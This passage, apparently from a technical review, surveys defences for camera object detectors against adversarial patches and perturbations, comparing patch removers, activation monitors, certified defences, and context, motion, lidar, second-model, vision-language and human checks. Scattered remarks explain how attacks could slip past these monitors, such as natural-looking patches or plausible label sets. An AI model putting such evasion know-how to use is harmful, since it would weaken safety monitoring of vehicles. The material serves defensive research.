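Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, testing 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Their main results are for patches that hide people. Average precision was 30.7% with no defence. After the defence removed the suspected patch, it was 58.9% with Jedi, 60.9% with SAC and 76.1% with PAD.

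These figures do not show how often each method would raise a correct or false alarm. In the same benchmark, a method called NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet did more to stop the attacks with only average accuracy. A defence can stop a patch from working by covering just part of it, but can also do harm if it covers something else. In tests with printed patches, for instance, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches. A monitor that made the same mistake would raise false alarms when people were in view.

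Patches that look natural are harder to find. The areas SAC marked had an overlap of 21.2% with patches from an attack called T-SEA, but only 0.07% with the more natural-looking patches of GNAP. NAPGuard's overlap was 77.2% for T-SEA and 10.6% for GNAP. Without any defence, the GNAP patches left average precision at 73.5%, compared with 36.6% for T-SEA, so an attacker who uses natural-looking patches gives up some of the attack's strength.

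Training data also matters. Average precision with SAC was only 4.2% against AdvCloak, a clothing pattern absent from SAC's training data. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, still without AdvCloak, average precision rose to 71.3%.

Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, but Jedi and PAD resisted them better. Zheng and colleagues explain that a patch with low entropy can evade Jedi, but lowering the entropy also weakens the attack, while PAD's large segmentation model makes it difficult to compute a useful gradient. Jedi's resistance is more reassuring, because a better search method could overcome PAD's without weakening the patch. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

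### Comparing internal activity with normal activity

Each layer of a network turns an image into a set of numbers called activations. An attacked image can look normal to a person but produce unusual activations. One way to measure this is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here $f$ is the list of activations for the new image, $\mu$ is their average on clean images, and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The values (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the second pair breaks the usual pattern.

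This test does not depend on missing detections. But Boughdiri and colleagues warn that such distances often work less well on deeper networks and complex data. Obadinma and colleagues tested a similar score on classifiers and found that it identified an ordinary attack almost perfectly but was much weaker against one that only raised confidence.

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017), an early activation monitor for image classifiers, compares patterns of activation instead of distances from an average. In its simplest form, it records a 1 for each unit in a late layer whose activation is above a threshold and a 0 for each other unit. A second classifier then compares this code with stored examples. Lu and colleagues tested the monitor on single-step and repeated gradient attacks and on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. In an application that checked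 whether a photograph and its depth map showed a real scene, it rejected 9.4% of clean, genuine examples.

Confident wrong answers tended to produce more abnormal activations, making them easier to catch. On CIFAR-10, SafetyNet's classifier had an average confidence of 69% to 75% on attacks designed to fool both it and the monitor, compared with 95% on clean images. Lu and colleagues therefore added a rule that rejects an image if the second-highest class probability is more than a quarter of the highest. The rule rejected 44% to 63% of these attacks and 7.2% of clean images.

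If the same pattern holds for object detectors, an attacker would find it hard to produce a wrong label that has both high confidence and normal activations. But SafetyNet resisted attacks partly because its second classifier gives almost no gradient, which Lu and colleagues call gradient obfuscation. An attack that does not rely on that gradient might do better.

AEGIS, the classifier monitor that Boughdiri and colleagues published in June 2026, also uses activations. Its first stage separates clean images from five types of attack. It then checks ten altered copies of the image for changes in the label and the activations. If the original label is "car" and the copies are labelled "bus" six times, "car" three times and "truck" once, seven of the ten labels have changed. AEGIS compares activations across copies of the same image, so it doesn't need a stored average from clean data.

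AEGIS did best on single-step gradient attacks, with an AUROC of 96.1%, followed by PGD (94.2%), patches (91.0%), changes to texture or context (89.4%) and geometric changes such as rotation (88.3%). AUROC fell to 86.5% on an attack absent from its training, which combined PGD with geometric changes. The first stage alone caught 89.6% of attacks and rejected 3.8% of clean images.

These results are for small images with one label each, and none of the attacks targeted AEGIS itself. It is also unclear how the final stage was trained. Boughdiri and colleagues say they trained it only on clean images, but it has to distinguish five types of attack, which it could not learn from clean images alone.

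There is much less evidence for activation monitors on attacked object detectors. Winter and colleagues describe RobustDet, a detector with a built-in component that distinguishes clean from attacked images, but later research suggests this component works mainly on strong perturbations. A monitor could also test the activations behind each box. This might expose a "car" box on empty road, but an attack that removed every box would leave no boxes to test. Testing activations across the whole image avoids that problem, although one mislabelled pedestrian may barely affect the result.

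### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all the images it checks are clean. Suppose an attacker alters one frame in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

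About 1 alarm in 106 is therefore real. At 30 frames per second, the monitor would raise about 18 false alarms a minute. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500.

With the same share of attacks, only about 1 alarm in 425 from the first stage of AEGIS would be real, and about 1 in 790 from the part of X-Detect that uses altered copies. X-Detect's combined monitor had no false alarms on the 1,700 ordinary videos in the white-box test, but that is too few videos to show that the rate is zero. With a true false-alarm rate of 0.18%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, if one customer in 10,000 used a patch, only about 1 alarm in 21 would be real.

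Waiting for three alarms in a row may help little, because a textured wall that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another in the next frame. If false alarms were independent, the monitor would still catch about 86% of three-frame attacks, and almost 99% of its alarms would be real if one sequence in 10,000 was attacked. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, only about 1 alarm in 95 is real, which is hardly better than before.

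At 18 false alarms a minute, a system could run a slower check after each alarm, but it could not make an emergency stop each time.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within certain limits, even an adaptive one, can cause a particular failure. The proof does not cover other kinds of failure.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, combine an ordinary object detector with a second model that estimates where objects are present. If the second model finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm. The second model is hard to fool with a patch because each of its internal features depends on only a small area of the image. In each direction, a patch can affect at most

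$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features, where $p$ is the patch's width, $r$ is the width of the area behind each feature, and $s$ is the distance between neighbouring areas. A 32-pixel patch with 17-pixel areas spaced 8 pixels apart affects at most 6 features in each direction. The model can then limit the influence of those few features on its answer.

For each object that passes the certification test, DetectorGuard guarantees that the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm, provided the attacker uses one patch within the allowed size. The defence reduced performance on clean images by less than 1%.

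The guarantee applies only when an attack makes a detection vanish. If a patch changes "car" to "bus" but leaves the box in place, the system raises no alarm because the box still accounts for the object. Xiang and Mittal argue that a vehicle can often stop safely despite a wrong label, and suggest a separate classifier where the label matters. The system can also miss false boxes on background, because it accepts a box even when the second model finds no object there.

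DetectorGuard might still raise an alarm for EMS-YOLO's output, since none of the five real objects has a box. But a perturbation across the whole image can affect every feature in the second model, so the proof would not apply.

To counter patches that hide objects, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, cover different parts of the image and run the detector on each version. They aim to cover the patch completely without knowing its size, shape or position. For certain objects, they can prove that the system will still detect them under any attack within the limits. This guarantee does not rule out additional false boxes. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

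Certified defences can be less accurate than uncertified ones in ordinary tests. Against one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which are both certified, compared with 86.6% with PAD, which is not.

Median smoothing can certify labels as well as positions. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, add random noise to 2,000 copies of an image, run the detector on each, and take the median of every box coordinate. Their proof limits how far a perturbation can move that median:

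$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.5)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.5)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\varepsilon$ is the $\ell_2$ budget and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.36$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the median under attack must stay between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the results for the original image with noise added. If these percentiles put the left edge of a car's box at 96 and 105 pixels, no attack within the budget can move that edge outside this range. The label is certified if it is the same at both percentiles.

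The method also limits the number of boxes an attack can produce, so its certified average precision accounts for false detections. Its guarantee is therefore the most relevant of the three to an attack that leaves a full list of wrong boxes.

YOLOv3's certified average precision was only 4.21%, and smoothing reduced its average precision on clean images from 48.66% to 31.93%. An actual attack lowered recall by just 1.1%, so the guarantee may greatly understate the detector's robustness. But that attack used only 20 steps and five noise samples per gradient estimate, and a stronger one might do more damage.

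The certified budget of 0.36 is also very small. Changing every value in a 416 by 416 pixel colour image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 22.6, more than 60 times the budget. Running the detector 2,000 times per image would take about a minute at 0.03 seconds per run, which is too slow for live video.

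## Checking detections against context, time, other sensors and other models

A detection can have an ordinary box, label and score and still make no sense in context. A monitor can compare it with the objects around it, its movement over the last few frames, a reading from another sensor, the output of another model, or a person's judgement of the image.

The table gives the likely results for the image with five objects, judging by how each check works. Nobody seems to have tried these checks on EMS-YOLO's output.

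| Check | All five boxes vanish | All five labels are wrong | All five boxes move to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene context | Alarm, if the monitor also tests regions without a box | Alarm, unless the wrong labels suit the scene | Alarm likely |
| Motion against label | No alarm | Alarm, if the right and wrong classes move differently | Uncertain |
| Lidar | Alarm | Usually no alarm | Alarm |
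| Second model | Alarm, unless it makes the same error | Alarm, unless it makes the same error | Alarm, unless it makes the same error |
| Person looking at the frame | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

### Objects that do not fit the scene

A stop sign usually stands near a stop line, a zebra crossing or a street nameplate. If an attack changes its label to "speed limit", the new label fits these surroundings less well. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Connecting the Dots* to build SCEME, a monitor for the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN.

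SCEME takes the regions that the detector proposes and links each one to all the others and to the scene as a whole. A recurrent network then updates each region's features with information from the rest of the image. Its gates, which are lists of numbers, control how much of the old features to keep and how much to take from elsewhere. They therefore record how the region relates to its surroundings. The features and the gates together form the region's context profile:

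$$x = [r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}]$$

Here $r$ is the list of features and the four $\gamma$ terms are the gates.

SCEME uses autoencoders to decide whether a profile is normal. These networks compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. Each class has its own autoencoder, trained only on clean images. If the detector labels a region "bus", SCEME passes the region's profile to the bus autoencoder. This network was trained on buses in their usual surroundings, so it should reconstruct a car's profile poorly. SCEME raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. A separate autoencoder for background checks regions that the detector classified as empty, so SCEME can also find hidden objects.

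On COCO images, SCEME reached an AUROC of 0.959 for mislabelled objects, 0.984 for hidden objects and 0.886 for fabricated ones. A version of feature squeezing that Li and colleagues adapted to image regions scored between 0.578 and 0.682. SCEME kept most of its advantage when the autoencoders received only the region's features and nothing from the gates, scoring 0.901, 0.976 and 0.810, perhaps because those features already cover much of the surrounding image.

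In another test, SCEME was tried on 1,000 attacked stop signs that the detector had mislabelled. It caught 54% of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 89% at 5%. These false-alarm rates are per region, not per image. If the detector proposes ten regions for each object, an image with 7.7 objects, the COCO average, has 77 regions. Assuming false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.1% would then cause a false alarm on about 7% of clean images, and a rate of 1% on more than half.

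All of these attacks altered a single object or patch of background in each image, so the rest of the scene could still be used to check the detection. The attack on EMS-YOLO changed the whole image and left no correct detection for comparison. The features it disturbed might still give large reconstruction errors, but the tests do not show this. An attacker can also choose several wrong labels that plausibly appear together, as CAA does, and these might pass a context check.

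Unusual scenes cause the opposite error, where the monitor flags a correct detection as suspect. A horse on a motorway is out of context, so a monitor might flag it just when the driver most needs a warning. Li and colleagues trained autoencoders for only the 11 most common of COCO's 80 classes, so the rarer classes had no check.

### Labels that do not match the motion

Context from a single frame is sometimes ambiguous. A box labelled "person" in the centre of the image could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped vehicle, or it could be the car ahead with a wrong label. If the box stays in the centre while the vehicle drives at 40 miles per hour, the object is very unlikely to be a pedestrian. Man, Muller and colleagues use this kind of evidence in PercepGuard, a monitor presented in *That Person Moves Like A Car*.

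PercepGuard reads only the position, height and width of an object's box in each frame, without the pixels inside it. A recurrent network keeps a running summary $g$ of the track and guesses the object's class from it:

$$g_i = R(b_i,\ g_{i-1}), \qquad c'_i = \arg\max_k\, C_k(g_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the box in frame $i$, $R$ updates the summary, and $C_k$ is the network's confidence that the track belongs to class $k$. After at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if its predicted class $c'_i$ differs from the detector's label. Unlike the rule that FAME checked, this test needs no earlier correct label, so it could detect the error even if the detector had mislabelled a pedestrian from the start.

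Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on BDD100K driving videos, with patches that made a YOLOv3 detector label cars as people. PercepGuard caught more than 99% of the attacks that were not designed to evade it and raised a false alarm on 5% of ordinary tracks. They also put a screen on the back of a vehicle, or projected images onto it, and filmed from a car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of the 45 attacks in these recordings. Both misses happened at about 2 miles per hour, a normal walking speed.

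A false-alarm rate of 5% per track is high for a busy street. If errors on different tracks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five objects in view and 64% with 20. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that PercepGuard warn the planner about an anomaly instead of telling it to ignore the object.

The PercepGuard paper gives the delay as 0.17 seconds, the time five frames take at 30 frames per second. But its videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered almost a second of movement. At 30 frames per second, an object moves only a sixth as far between frames, so PercepGuard may need more than five frames to recognise the object's motion.

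Cars and people are easy to tell apart by motion, but a car labelled "bus" still moves like a road vehicle, and a stop sign labelled "umbrella" may not move at all relative to the road. Man and colleagues argue that broad groups such as vehicles and pedestrians are enough for safety. That is reasonable for braking, but a check based on those groups would miss many of the wrong labels in Chow and colleagues' attack. Local habits also matter, so Man and colleagues advise against training PercepGuard on American videos and using it in the United Kingdom without further training.

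PercepGuard did worse in another group's test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a paper on a defence against patches, followed PercepGuard's own settings for the attack and measured an F1-score of 0.781 with 147 attacked sequences. PercepGuard's original results would give about 0.97 with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary tracks. In two later studies, *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) and *FlyTrap* (2025), PercepGuard flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

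For EMS-YOLO's five background boxes, the result would depend on how the boxes moved. A box fixed to the roadside drifts across the image as the vehicle passes, as a parked car does, so a "car" label might look plausible. A related monitor, *VOGUES*, estimates an object's parts and checks that they behave consistently over time. It caught 96.78% of attacks on average, with a false-alarm rate of 3.29%. A "person" box on empty road should fail such a check because it contains no body parts.

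A simpler temporal check compares each box with its predicted position. In the first attacked frame, the five real objects would lose their boxes and five new boxes would appear elsewhere, which is a strong warning sign. If the false boxes stayed in place, later frames would be consistent with one another. The monitor would therefore have to react at the start of the attack or keep a record of the objects that disappeared.

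Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but can let a short attack through. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes raising an alarm only if the detector's outputs on a frame and on a simplified copy of it disagree for longer than the tracker keeps a lost object. With the 60-frame setting mentioned earlier, this would take two seconds, and Jia and colleagues' attack on a tracker would be over long before then.

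### Lidar and radar

A lidar scanner measures the distance to many points around a vehicle. For each box in the camera image, a monitor can look up the lidar points in the corresponding region of space in front of the camera. If they all lie on the road surface, the box contains no object. If a group of points stands above the road but has no box, the detector may have missed an object. Man and colleagues suggest using lidar to find missed objects because PercepGuard cannot test an object without a box.

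If EMS-YOLO's five false boxes were on empty road, lidar would therefore contradict its output in two ways, by detecting nothing inside the boxes and five solid objects outside them. But if a false box were on a wall or a tree, which also count as background, a lidar monitor would detect something solid there and might accept the box. Wrong class labels are even harder to catch. The lidar points may reveal that a bus has been confused with a car, because a bus is much larger, but a pedestrian and a statue have nearly the same shape.

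Distance also limits this check. Suppose a lidar takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically. At 20 metres, it records about 90 points on a person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall. At 100 metres, it records three or four, which is too few to distinguish a pedestrian from a post, and rain could cause the lidar to miss the person.

The sensors' data must also be synchronized. If a lidar scans ten times a second and its data arrive one scan late, a car crossing the road at 15 metres per second will have moved 1.5 metres. The car's lidar points may then fall outside its detection box, even though both sensors work correctly. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats this timing as a target for attackers.

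When two sensors disagree, the monitor must determine which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that attacks on the camera did much more harm to a combined system than the radar attacks it tested. It proposes estimating the reliability of the camera and the radar separately, checking that they agree, and switching towards the more reliable one. If a single frame doesn't show which sensor is wrong, earlier frames may help. The paper leaves the delay, the computation required and the reliability of the choice between sensors for future work, so the design is not yet proven as a monitor.

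An attacker who controls several sensors can make their readings support the same false story. Man and colleagues measured this with a version of PercepGuard that also used the vehicle's own speed and the relative speed of each object. They tested it in a simulator against attackers who knew about the monitor:

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Successful mislabelling attacks that PercepGuard caught |
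|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.7% |

The lidar added little protection because PercepGuard could already infer an object's relative speed from changes in the size of its box. The vehicle's own speed was more useful because the camera boxes do not reveal it directly. A sensor added for monitoring should therefore measure something the monitor cannot already infer. These figures concern the speed of objects and do not measure how often lidar would expose a box on empty road.

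### A second model

A second model can check the detector without extra hardware, but it receives the same attacked image. Nguyen and colleagues note that common models may share vulnerabilities, so two popular detectors might fail together. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested how much shared vulnerabilities matter by pairing object detectors with instance segmentation models, which outline each object's shape as well as naming its class.

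Their monitor counts a pair of outputs as consistent if the two models give the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU of at least 0.5. With $D$ consistent pairs, $N_{\text{det}}$ detections and $N_{\text{seg}}$ segmented objects, the consistency score is

$$C = \frac{2D}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

Chen and colleagues write $C$ in an equivalent form, as the harmonic mean of $D/N_{\text{det}}$ and $D/N_{\text{seg}}$. If the detector puts five boxes on background and the segmentation model finds the five real objects, $C$ is 0. It is also 0 if the detector reports nothing or gives all five objects wrong labels. The monitor raises an alarm when $C$ falls below a threshold.

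They attacked each of 11 models on 1,000 street images, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. The attack on one Faster R-CNN detector cut its mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%. The same images also harmed segmentation models that the attack had not targeted:

| Segmentation model | mAP, clean images (%) | mAP, attack on Faster R-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, same type of feature network | 19.8 | 1.5 |
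| Mask R-CNN, deeper version of that network | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Mask2Former, transformer feature network | 21.0 | 9.4 |

The first Mask R-CNN model lost more than 90% of its accuracy, but as a monitor it formed one of the best pairs with the attacked detector, with an AUROC of 99.9%. Both models' outputs were wrong, but they differed in the number, labels and sizes of the detected objects. The two models' outputs were also very similar on clean images, so any difference stood out. All 30 pairs had an AUROC above 85%, and most exceeded 95%.

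A loss of accuracy on transferred attacks therefore overstates how often two models make the same error, but it is still useful for judging what happens after an alarm. Mask2Former kept almost half its accuracy and might provide some usable output, while the similar Mask R-CNN model kept almost none. DINO, the most resistant detector in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, might also provide usable output after an alarm, as long as the attacker does not target it directly.

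Chen and colleagues' attack wasn't designed to produce a particular wrong output, which probably made it easier to catch. It made Faster R-CNN report far more objects than Mask R-CNN, especially riders and motorcycles, so an upper limit on the count might have caught it too. A mislabelling attack that pushed both models towards the same wrong class would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues came closer to this by attacking both models at once. For one pair of models, mAP fell below 0.4% on both, but the consistency score was only 0.34, compared with 0.91 on clean images. When they also designed the attack to make the two outputs agree, the AUROC for detecting it was still about 0.95.

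The score is much less sensitive to a single error. If both models find the same 20 objects on a street and disagree only about one pedestrian's label, $C$ is 0.95, which is higher than the clean average for that pair. Chen and colleagues say that even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms. A monitor would have to examine each disagreement separately to protect one pedestrian, and ordinary detectors disagree often.

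The two models together have 350 megabytes of parameters and process 20 frames per second. That is about four times as fast as Wu and colleagues' ten-version system on its embedded computer, although the hardware may differ. Few other checks of this kind have a published speed that might suit live video.

### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model accepts an image and a question in ordinary words, so an engineer could show it a box that the detector labelled "bus" and ask what the box contains. The model is trained on far more varied data than a detector for road users, so it might recognise an unusual but real object that a context monitor would reject. It might also share fewer errors with the detector, but there is little evidence on this yet.

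Liang and colleagues tested five small models of this type as detectors. Each model had to locate the single person in a street scene, with and without an adversarial patch:

| Model | Found the person without a patch | Failed because of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 27.6% | 35.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 51.1% | 9.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 86.7% | 15.4% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 87.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3% | 39.7% |

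The patch failures again exclude images where a plain grey patch was enough to hide the person. MiniCPM-V 4.6 resisted its patch well but missed the person in almost half of the clean scenes, so if it had to confirm every detection independently, it would often disagree with a correct detector. LFM2.5-VL-3B did well on both measures, though it would still disagree with a perfect detector on about 12% of clean scenes.

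Checking a box that a detector has already drawn may be easier than finding a person from scratch, so these rates could be too pessimistic for a monitor. The patches also targeted the models directly. An attacker who knew only the detector would probably do less damage to a separate vision-language model, but Liang and colleagues did not measure this. According to the paper on camera-radar fusion, researchers must establish such models' calibration, delay and robustness to attacks before the models can serve as trustworthy monitors. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also calls their robustness to physical patches a major concern.

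Some newer driving systems write out their reasoning before they choose a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the reasoning matches the path, with extra information about the vehicle's position in its lane. False alarms were common, and some unsafe paths were consistent with the reasoning behind them. A wrong detection could easily cause this. If the detector misses an obstacle, the reasoning and the path can both treat the road as empty, and the language model will find no contradiction unless it has an independent view of the road.

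### People who check a sample of frames

A person looking at the image can recognise a wrong label, a box on empty road or a missing object without relying on any of the assumptions above. Checking every frame would take too much work, so an operator would have to choose a sample.

A small sample is enough to reveal an attack if the attack is constant. Suppose 90% of detections are wrong, and a reviewer checks one detection in each of five attacked frames. The chance that all five are correct is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. One error would be weak evidence of an attack, because detectors also make mistakes without one. Four or more errors would be stronger evidence, because the chance of seeing that many is about 92% under this attack, compared with 0.7% for a detector that is normally wrong 20% of the time.

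Rare attacks need a much larger sample. If an attacker alters one frame in 1,000, the chance that a random sample of $n$ frames includes at least one attacked frame is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

For this to reach 95%, $n$ must be at least 2,995. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each frame would need about 25 hours. If the reviewer overlooks one wrong frame in five, the number of frames required rises to about 3,740.

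A reviewer may also see an attacked frame without recognising the attack. In Yatbaz and colleagues' test data, the detector missed at least one road user in about 15% of ordinary frames. At that rate, a sample of 2,995 frames would contain about 460 ordinary failures and perhaps three attacked frames, so the reviewer might have no reason to suspect an attacker.

Attacks on video usually affect several frames in a row, so evenly spread samples are less effective than the formula suggests. A reviewer who checks one frame per minute has a 5% chance of seeing an attack that lasts three seconds. If the attack happened once a day, the reviewer would need 59 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Human review is therefore too slow to stop a vehicle, but it can reveal that a detector has been failing for weeks.

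A reviewer can make the sample more useful by drawing it from frames that an automatic monitor has flagged. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of attacked frames and 5% of clean ones, and one frame in 1,000 is attacked. About 1.8% of flagged frames are then attacked, and the reviewer needs to check only 168 of them for a 95% chance of including an attacked frame. The reviewer should still check some frames at random, because the flagged frames don't include attacks that the monitor misses.
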